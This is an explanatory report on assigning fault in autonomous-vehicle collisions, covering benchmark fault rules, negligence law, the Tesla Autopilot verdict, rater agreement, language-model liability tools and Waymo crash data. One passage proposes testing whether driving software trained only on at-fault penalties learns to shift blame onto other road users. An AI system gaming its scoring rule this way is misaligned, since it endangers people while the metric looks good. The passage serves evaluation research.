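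A further experiment supports this. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained the imitation version of ReCogDrive on edited scenes where it had to brake. Before this training, seeing an inserted object increased the share of test scenes in which the model planned a safe path by 0.5 percentage points. Afterward, the increase was 41.4 points. The model's NAVSIM score fell slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0, so the benchmark favors the original version, which drives into pedestrians. Changing the fault rule would not fix this unless the benchmark also included more scenes where the vehicle has to brake.

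### Do rankings depend on the rule?

None of these benchmark papers scores the same software under two different fault rules. The NAVSIM researchers checked whether the ranking depended on the weights for progress, comfort and time to collision, and found that the top three entries in their competition stayed the same with equal weights. They did not report a similar check for the fault rule, which they list among the things they want to improve.

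The margins between systems are small enough that the rule for assigning fault matters. The two systems with eight cameras differed by 0.6 points out of 100 over about 12,000 scenes. An at-fault collision typically lowers a system's score for that scene by around 0.9 out of 1. If a stricter rule added about 80 more at-fault collisions (0.7% of the scenes) to the higher-scoring system's count than to the other's, the gap would disappear. However, training the same system three times gave scores from 83.3 to 84.4, so a 0.6-point gap may mean little anyway.

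The choice of scenarios can change which driving software ranks higher. Distelzweig and colleagues compared software trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based planner. In all eight traffic settings, the trained software did better on 1,000 difficult scenarios and worse on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Its rate of at-fault collisions was lowest in traffic controlled by the same kind of software and highest in traffic that replayed recorded movements. A published at-fault rate therefore means little unless readers know the traffic model and the choice of scenarios, even if everyone uses the same fault rule.

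### Comparing the rules with planted defects

Researchers could compare fault rules by making several copies of a competent planner, each with a known defect. One copy would ignore vehicles behind it when changing lanes, one would pass cyclists too closely, one would brake hard for no reason, and one would fail to slow down for people at the curb. The researchers would run the original and all the copies through the same scenarios, keep every collision, and score each one under every rule.

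A rule that gives a faulty copy the same score as the original can't detect that defect. Judging by their wording, the nuPlan and NAVSIM rules would probably miss the copies that ignore vehicles behind them or brake for no reason, because those copies would mostly be hit from behind. The researchers should also include a harmless variant that drives a little differently from the recorded human, to check whether a rule penalizes departures from the recording.

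Testers would need to run every simulation twice, once with recorded traffic and once with traffic that reacts to the vehicle. If a strict rule that counts every collision penalizes the harmless variant of the driving software only in recorded traffic, it is better to improve the simulated traffic and drop the exemption for collisions that were not the vehicle's fault.

One way to test whether software learns to exploit a fault rule is to train two copies of the same planner, one penalized for every collision and the other only for at-fault collisions, and then count all the collisions each has in simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle. If the second copy had fewer at-fault collisions but more excused ones than the first, it would have learned to shift fault to other road users.

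Researchers could also use the planted defects to compare search algorithms. They could run the plain search, the RSS search, the search rewarded for variety and a combination of the last two for the same number of simulator steps, then count the defects each one exposes.

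## Do people agree on who was at fault?

Testers can plant defects to see whether a fault rule catches them, but they can check whether the rule assigns fault correctly only by comparing it with human judgment. If two careful people often disagree about who was at fault in a collision, no rule can consistently match both. A tester who wants a rule to be right 99% of the time therefore needs to know how often people agree.

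### How police, insurers and courts decide

Police officers are usually the first to judge who was at fault in a crash. They inspect the scene, talk to witnesses and record which traffic rules they think someone broke. They often do this before the best evidence is available, as happened after the Tempe crash.

Insurers judge the crash again because someone has to pay for the damage. A claims adjuster reads the police report, looks at photographs and often estimates how a court would divide the fault. Insurers in Ontario have less discretion because a regulation matches common types of collision to diagrams with fixed shares of fault, which they must apply regardless of the weather or visibility. Two adjusters who use the diagrams should nearly always agree, partly because the regulation makes them ignore facts that could matter.

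Only a small share of crashes reaches a court. A jury decides what probably happened and, in most US states, gives each party a percentage of the fault. State law then determines what the percentages mean for the injured person's claim. All but one of the states use one of three approaches, according to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*:

- **Contributory negligence.** An injured person who was at all at fault recovers nothing. Even 1% of the fault is enough, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018) explains.
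- **Pure comparative negligence.** The payment falls in proportion to the injured person's share. In an example from Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, someone who was 75% at fault still recovers 25% of their losses.
- **Modified comparative negligence.** The payment falls in the same way, but only up to a cutoff. In some states a person who was 50% at fault recovers nothing, while in others the cutoff is 51%.

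Suppose a driver turns left across the path of a speeding car, they collide, and the turning driver sues for losses of $100,000. The table shows what the turning driver receives if the jury sets their share of the fault at 10%, 50% or 51%:

| Rule | 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 51% at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $90,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
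| Modified, cutoff at 50% | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, cutoff at 51% | $90,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

According to Get Gordon's *What is Louisiana's Modified Comparative Fault Law*, Georgia uses the 50% cutoff and Florida the 51% cutoff. A turning driver whom the jury finds 50% at fault would therefore get nothing in Georgia and $50,000 in Florida. At 51%, the driver would get nothing in Florida either, and it is hard to believe that anyone can judge fault to within one percentage point.

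The rule can also change over time. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB 431* (2025) replaced pure comparative fault with a 51% cutoff from January 1, 2026. Mondaq's *Louisiana Ends Pure Comparative Fault* reports that the governor signed it on May 28, 2025. A driver who was 60% at fault for a $100,000 loss would have received $40,000 under the old law and receives nothing under the new one. If testers labeled collisions by who won in court, they would have to relabel such cases even though nobody had driven differently. The jury's percentages make better labels because they are set before the cutoff is applied.

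### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

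In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share comes to about $42.6 million, or $1.29 million per percentage point of fault. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

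In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs blamed three features of the design:

- Autopilot worked on a road it wasn't designed for.
- It did too little to make the driver pay attention.
- It didn't brake automatically for objects outside the lane.

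Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

Either an attentive driver or a better design might have been enough to prevent the crash. If so, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each side a degree of responsibility of 1, which can't explain a split of 67 to 33. The jury had to weigh a driver's carelessness against a product's design without a legal formula for doing so.

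The plaintiffs also didn't have to prove that Tesla was careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, points out that the jury considered only strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Tesla's 33% therefore doesn't measure how badly the software drove compared with a competent driver, so a tester who used it to label the car's driving would be confusing product liability with driving fault.

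The same split could have had a different result if the injured person had been the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states.

US District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

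None of this shows whether a second jury would have chosen 67 and 33. Jurors discuss a case until they settle on one set of numbers, so the verdict doesn't show how far apart they were at the start. Bloom found that the evidence supported the verdict, but the same evidence might also have supported 50 and 50, or 80 and 20.

### Scoring responsibility for research

Crash researchers sometimes need fault labels for thousands of drivers. For example, to find out whether a drug makes driving more dangerous, they can compare how often it is found in drivers who were responsible for their crashes and in drivers who weren't.

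Robertson and Drummer published an influential scoring method for judging a driver's fault in 1994. A rater scores eight factors that might excuse the driver, such as the condition of the road, the type of crash and the difficulty of the driving task, with higher scores for better excuses. A driver with a total of 12 or less is culpable, one with 13 to 15 contributed to the crash, and one with more than 15 is not culpable. Two raters who differ by one point over how much a wet road excuses the driver can put the same driver in different categories.

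Brubacher, Chan and Asbridge adapted the method in 2012 so that a computer could score drivers from British Columbia police reports. A program always gives the same report the same score, so raters no longer disagree. But the score depends on what the police officer noticed and wrote down, and two officers might describe the same crash differently.

Studies that compare raters often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

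$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each labeled cases independently but used each label at their actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters for collisions found by an adversarial search, because most of them are not the ego vehicle's fault. Suppose two engineers each label 90% of the collisions "not at fault" and agree on 90% of all cases. By chance alone they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so kappa is only $(0.90 - 0.82)/0.18 \approx 0.44$. Despite their 90% agreement, they may disagree about many of the collisions that matter most.

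Raters can also agree and still be wrong. In 2007, af Wåhlberg and Dorn questioned the division of crashes into culpable and non-culpable. If non-culpable crashes have nothing to do with how someone drives, they should happen more or less at random, after allowing for how much each person drives. Suppose one bus driver gets hit from behind three times a year, while colleagues on the same routes get hit once in three years. Every rater may call each crash non-culpable, but the pattern suggests that the driver is doing something to cause them, like Koopman's robotaxi that brakes too hard.

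Testers could check a fault rule the same way, by counting the collisions it excuses for two versions of the driving software in the same reactive traffic.

### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether people judge a machine differently from a human who makes the same mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and can step in. A pedestrian dies in each story. In one version, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver makes a mistake. In the other, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both make a mistake.

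In the first study, 786 people in the United States each read about one of four cars. They rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how far each had caused the death, on a scale of 100 points. The researchers combined the two ratings because the answers didn't differ significantly. The table gives the average for the primary driver, followed by the average for the secondary driver:

| Primary and secondary driver | Only the secondary driver errs | Both err |
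| --- | --- | --- |
| Human and human | 21 and 84 | 74 and 74 |
| Human and machine | 19 and 84 | 78 and 53 |
| Machine and human | 16 and 87 | 57 and 73 |
| Machine and machine | 22 and 81 | 68 and 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver heavily, human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine 16 to 24 points less than the human. A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. People gave a machine driving alone a blame rating of 76 when it failed to swerve, compared with 60 when it was the primary driver beside a human and 49 when it was the secondary driver. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are worse drivers doesn't explain the difference.

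Individual answers varied more when both drivers erred. In the two cars shared by a human and a machine, the published confidence intervals suggest that ratings of the machine had a standard deviation of about 26 to 28 points when only one driver made a mistake, and 35 to 37 points when both did. When both erred and the machine was the primary driver, ratings within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 22 to 92. Some of this spread may only reflect differences in how people use the scale, but the spread is too large to treat the average as everyone's view.

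In a third study, 973 people judged drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The researchers counted hitting five as the mistake. In the cars with two drivers, a mistake raised a driver's rating by only about 12 points when the secondary driver intervened, compared with 63 in the first study. People apparently agreed much less about whether the driver had done anything wrong, since some think a driver shouldn't swerve into someone who wasn't in danger. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

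People also blamed those who had no control. In the second study, a passenger in a fully autonomous car that failed to swerve received a blame score of 33. Fault rules based on causes or duties would assign that passenger no fault.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car made mistakes. McGee's crash was roughly such a case, since neither he nor the car braked. The jury gave him the larger share of the blame, as the experiments would suggest, but it was not lenient with Tesla, which it ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

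In three experiments reported in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025), almost 6,000 participants judged collisions in which another driver was at fault. They held the maker of a blameless autonomous vehicle more liable than either the driver or the maker of a human-driven vehicle in the same position. Participants also paid more attention to the autonomous vehicle and more readily imagined what it could have done to avoid the collision.

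The two findings are compatible because the situations differ. In Awad and colleagues' studies, a careless human in the same car could take the blame, whereas in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments the autonomous vehicle had done nothing wrong. Both findings are a problem for testers who ask people to label simulated collisions, because the labels may depend on who they think was driving. Testers can avoid this by showing people the vehicles' movements without saying which vehicle is automated.

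### Language models that assign fault

If language models judged fault as people do, testers could label thousands of collisions cheaply. *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrafficRAG, a system that writes liability reports from crash videos. One model describes the crash in words. The system uses this description to search 265 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 671 earlier cases, then picks laws and cases that support each other. A second model writes the report and divides the liability.

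The researchers built a dataset of 1,584 cases for training and testing. On the test cases, TrafficRAG's liability split was off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| What the system could consult | Average error in the split |
| --- | --- |
| Neither laws nor cases | 31.8 points |
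| Laws only | 23.6 points |
| Earlier cases only | 15.7 points |
| Both | 10.4 points |
| Both, matched to each other | 5.5 points |

Earlier cases reduced the error more than the law did, which suggests that the percentages come largely from custom. A traffic code can establish that a driver who opens a car door into a cyclist's path broke a rule, but it is less likely to specify whether that driver's share of the fault should be 70% or 100%. A tester who wants a fault rule to produce percentages may therefore need past decisions as well as the traffic code.

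However, the average error is a poor guide to contested collisions, because the annotators verified, revised or left out cases with unclear facts or weak legal support. An average can also hide a few large mistakes. A system exactly right in 90% of cases and wrong by 55 points in the rest has an average error of 5.5 points.

*AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces the task to three answers: one party is mainly responsible, two parties share responsibility equally, or there was no accident. Its model first determines whether an accident happened, then finds the moment of contact and the parties involved, describes the likely cause, and finally assigns responsibility. It was right for 72% of accident videos and 81% of videos without an accident. Qwen3-VL, the general model it was built from, was right for 19% and 99%, mainly because it rarely detected accidents.

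The 72% therefore depends on both working out what happened and judging who was responsible. Testers using a simulator already know every position and speed, so they only need to judge who was responsible. The model might do better with that information, but the experiment didn't test this.

Three trained annotators labeled each video independently and settled disagreements in discussions with certified traffic safety specialists. Zhou and Zhang don't report how often the annotators disagreed at first, so readers can't tell whether 72% is far below human agreement or close to it. The categories also don't cover every division of fault. A party with more than 70% of the fault is mainly responsible, and parties with roughly 50% to 60% share it equally, so the jury's 67 to 33 split in the Tesla case fits neither category.

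Human judgment is largely missing from the labels used by Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave a language model eight frames from each dashcam video, together with written descriptions of the crash, and had it divide responsibility between the car with the camera and the other party. They then trained a smaller model on these labels and compared it with GPT-5, which had no such training:

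| Agreement with the language model's labels | GPT-5 | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same party mainly responsible | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Share within 10 percentage points | 79.1% | 90.1% |
| Exactly the same share | 38.5% | 79.1% |

The car with the camera was mainly responsible in 52% of the labeled videos, so two raters who guessed in those proportions would agree about half the time. If the test videos have the same balance, GPT-5's 89% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. This is good agreement, but both raters are language models, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. Tamura and Shin say the labels are not legal ground truth and human experts still need to check them.

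The trained model's success with exact shares is even weaker evidence of good judgment. If the labeling model tends to assign 70 to 30 where a person might assign 60 to 40, the trained model can reproduce that pattern without learning anything about fault. Tamura and Shin attribute the improvement to the model learning the percentages in its training data.

A first check would take little work because both projects used MM-AU, a public collection of dashcam accidents. Zhou and Zhang's annotators labeled 1,254 of its videos, and researchers could compare the language model's labels with the human ones wherever the two datasets overlap. If Zhou and Zhang published the three original votes for each video, researchers could also see whether those disagreements occur mainly on the videos that divided the annotators.

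### Measuring the upper limit

To find out how accurate a fault rule could be, researchers would need many independent judgments of the same collisions. For example, 21 experienced claims adjusters and crash investigators could each label the same 600 simulated collisions, including some from adversarial searches, as "at fault" or "not at fault" without discussing them. At five minutes per judgment, this would take about 1,050 hours of work.

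The researchers would use 11 of the raters to find the majority label for each collision, then count how often the other ten agreed with it. Using the same people for both steps would make agreement look higher than it is. Suppose raters agree with the majority label 98% of the time on 480 clear collisions and 60% of the time on 120 contested ones:

$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.60 \approx 0.90$$

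A rule that always gave the majority label would then match individual raters only about 90% of the time on average, and no rule could do better. A rule that scored 97% against one engineer's labels would probably reflect that engineer's habits.

The researchers should report accuracy separately for clear and contested collisions. In this example, a rule that gave the majority label in clear cases and flipped a coin in contested ones would score about 88%, only two points below the best possible rule. A single accuracy figure would barely distinguish the two rules, even though the first is useless for the contested fifth of the collisions.

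The study could also show why people disagree. Raters could judge 50 of the collisions again a month later without seeing their earlier answers. If they often contradicted themselves, much of the disagreement would be noise, and averaging over more raters would reduce it. The researchers could also give half the raters a definition, such as "a competent driver would have avoided this collision", and the other half none. If the raters with the definition agreed much more, most of the disagreement would be about what "fault" means, and testers could solve much of the problem by stating which meaning they use.

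Any collisions that still divide raters who share a definition and stick to their answers are the ones a fault rule should label "undecided".

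## What fault figures from driverless fleets can show

Researchers and journalists have sorted hundreds of real-world collisions involving driverless vehicles by apparent fault. In the United States, they rely mostly on reports that the companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The results look very good for Waymo, but a vehicle can have a low at-fault rate because it drives well or because other people are blamed for collisions it helped to cause.

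### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the reporting rules since June 16, 2025. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The deadline depends on severity:

- **Within five days:** crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, trigger an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow, and any crash in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.
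- **By the 15th of the following month:** other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage. If the damage is lower, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that companies must report these crashes regardless of who was at fault, and even if their vehicle wasn't moving. The order doesn't require them to report who was at fault. The closest it comes to addressing fault is its definition of involvement, which includes a vehicle that made no contact but contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision by braking, steering or accelerating.

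The company also writes the description of what happened, and it can ask NHTSA to keep that description confidential. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to file reports even if they haven't verified the information. The agency publishes the reports as submitted, apart from redactions. Companies don't have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

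The $1,000 rule treats a minor collision differently depending on which car hit the other. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the car behind dents its bumper, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company doesn't have to report the collision. It would have to if the robotaxi had dented the other car's bumper. The rule therefore removes minor collisions that people usually blame on the other driver, along with any evidence of needless braking in those collisions. It should also raise the share of reported crashes that are the robotaxi's fault, even if the robotaxi drives exactly as before.

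### Crash rates that ignore fault

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless vehicles with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. They used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies had to report even trivial contact. Human drivers rarely tell the police about a scratched bumper, so the researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes, and 64 of those involved Waymo vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat.

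Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Both comparisons count every crash regardless of fault and rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
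| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two injury comparisons show similar reductions, although their rates for human drivers differ by a factor of 2.5. Waymo raises the police figures to account for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. Its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, for a wider area that includes Oakland. The rate for Waymo's vehicles is also higher in Waymo's comparison, probably because Waymo counts every alleged injury, however slight.

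Waymo's method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An insurers' group reached a similar result by a different method, which makes Waymo's result more credible. However, about half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be injured. Waymo replies that this can't explain most of the difference, because crashes that trigger an airbag fell by 82% too, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

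Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data don't include untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair, but if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, Waymo's total excludes that crash.

### Insurance claims as a stand-in for fault

Waymo gives no fault figures for these crashes, saying that fault is a legal question. It points instead to two studies with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. The studies count liability claims, which people make against whoever they think owes them for damage or injury. Waymo (2024) describes these claims as a "proxy for at-fault collisions."

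| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Human comparison group | Over 600,000 claims in 125 billion miles | Over 500,000 claims in 200 billion miles |
| Property damage claims | 76% fewer | 9, with 78 expected (88% fewer) |
| Bodily injury claims | None | 2, with 26 expected (92% fewer) |

The 2023 study covered San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Waymo (2023). Insurance Journal reported that the researchers matched the human figures to the ZIP codes where Waymo drove. The 2024 study added Los Angeles and Austin, as well as a tougher comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars.

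Neither study is independent of Waymo. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* calls the 2024 study a "non-paid partnership" between the two companies, and several of its authors also worked on Waymo's own crash comparisons. The injury result also rests on only two claims, where 26 were expected. If chance is the only source of error, that is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 72% to 99%. Both claims were still open when Waymo announced the result, according to the passage quoted by Human Progress.

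A claim shows that someone thought Waymo should pay, which is not quite the same as Waymo being at fault. More importantly, a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi is unlikely to win a claim, however strangely the robotaxi braked. Claims therefore show how often a vehicle is to blame by insurers' usual standards, but they largely miss collisions that it provokes.

### Sorting real crashes by fault

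Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the driverless vehicle was the main contributor to each crash. For the 64 Waymo crashes, they answered "yes" five times, "maybe" five times and "no" 54 times. The at-fault share is therefore 8% if none of the "maybe" cases count and 16% if they all do, or 0.10 and 0.20 crashes per million miles.

Even the higher rate is low. If human drivers were mainly at fault in half of their crashes, their at-fault rate would be about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 90% to 95% lower. Insurance claims show a similar difference. But the researchers had to work from the companies' descriptions, nearly all of which contained redactions.

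Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* sorted all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or triggered an airbag:

| What happened | Crashes | Apparent fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, 19 times from behind | 24 | Mostly or entirely others |
| Another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind | 7 | Mostly or entirely others |
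| Another vehicle entered the Waymo's path | 4 | Mostly or entirely others |
| A bike or car hit a Waymo in an intersection | 2 | Mostly or entirely others |
| Another vehicle scraped the side of a Waymo | 3 | Unclear |
| A Waymo braked for a cat, and cars behind ran into it and each other | 1 | Unclear |
| A passenger opened a door into a bike or scooter | 3 | No driving error |
| A wheel came off | 1 | Waymo, but not its software |

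In two of the scrapes, the Waymo had stopped on a narrow street to let an oncoming truck through, and the truck clipped it. In the third, it had stopped partly between two lanes, and a car scraped it while trying to get past. The author thought the other drivers bore some responsibility in all three, but that Waymo's software could perhaps have handled the situation better. The company's report on the cat crash didn't contain enough information to tell whether the car should have noticed the cat sooner and braked more gently.

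Waymo's software was at fault in none of the 41 crashes that involved a driving error if the unclear cases were all other people's fault, and in four (10%) if they were all Waymo's. The choice of crashes to include matters about as much. Waymo's share of all 45 crashes is 2% if only the detached wheel counts against it, 11% if the unclear cases do too, and 18% if the three opened doors are also included. The author didn't count the doors as software failures, but where a car stops to let someone out is a driving decision. A cyclist who sued over one such incident that February alleged that the car was illegally parked and gave no alert, which Waymo denies.

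The result is most sensitive to crashes that the author considered clear. Other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind in 26 of the 37 crashes blamed on others. A car described as "stationary" may have been waiting at a red light for a minute or may have stopped abruptly a second earlier. If needless braking had contributed to six of the 26, the highest at-fault share would rise from 10% to 24%. In an earlier Understanding AI article, *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, the author accepted that erratic braking might have contributed to a few of the rear-end crashes.

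### Does "rarely at fault" mean safe?

Cruise's record shows that a low at-fault share proves little about safety. Teoh and colleagues judged that its driverless vehicles were not the main contributor in 32 of 41 crashes, or 78%. The period includes the San Francisco crash in which one of the vehicles dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's mileage isn't available, so we can't tell from these figures whether 41 crashes is high for the distance they drove.

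Because Waymo publishes its mileage, researchers can check whether other drivers run into its vehicles unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo vehicles rear-ended another car twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times over the same distance. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo vehicles 13 times, compared with about 22 times for human-driven cars. That is 40% fewer, but with so few crashes the true figure could be anything from 65% fewer to 3% more.

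Waymo's longer record is less favorable. Its vehicles had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers, compared with an 82% reduction for injury crashes overall. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

Waymo doesn't say how many times its vehicle was the one in front, but a rough estimate is possible. A typical rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers should be in front in about half of theirs:

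| Rear-end crashes | Expected for human drivers | Expected with the human driver in front | Waymo, in front or behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an injury | 169 | About 85 | 88 |
| With an airbag deployment | 57 | About 29 | 34 |

In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle cases. At that ratio, it would have been in front in about 76 of the 88 injury crashes and 29 of the 34 airbag crashes. This suggests that other drivers rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end human-driven cars.

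There is no good evidence that Waymo's braking causes its vehicles to be hit more often than ordinary cars. But Waymo's large safety advantage mostly disappears in the type of crash that people almost always blame on the other driver. This may be because a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit, however good its software is. Stops that human drivers don't expect may also offset the benefit of the software's gentler braking. Researchers can't separate these explanations using fault labels, but they could with recordings of how hard each vehicle braked before the impact, and why.

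Collisions at intersections are better evidence that Waymo's vehicles also avoid crashes that would have been other drivers' fault. The vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. If other drivers would have been to blame for half of the 404, Waymo avoided at least 187 of those 202 crashes. A vehicle that obeyed the rules but did nothing about other people's mistakes could hardly have done this.

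### California's notices for driverless vehicles

Police can also record a driverless vehicle's mistakes before anyone gets hurt. Until recently, California officers couldn't ticket these vehicles because a ticket had to name a licensed driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket.

Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, according to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains that the DMV then reviews the incident and investigates if necessary. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the DMV its account, or 24 hours in more serious cases,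 according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that a record of violations would let the DMV act on patterns.

The notices use the meaning of fault that is easiest to apply, breaking a traffic rule. They cover violations that led to no collision, which crash reports miss. But their number depends on how often an officer is watching, so a fleet that drives mostly downtown might receive more than an equally careful fleet in the suburbs. They also won't record needless braking that breaks no rule. The new regulations may help with this, because they also require companies to report hard-braking incidents to the DMV. If the reports include the reason for braking and the distance to the car behind, researchers could compare them with rear-end crashes.

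In November 2026, the California DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard," KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Neither Waymo's crash comparison nor the one by Teoh and colleagues includes freeways, so good results in both did not show how the vehicles would behave there.
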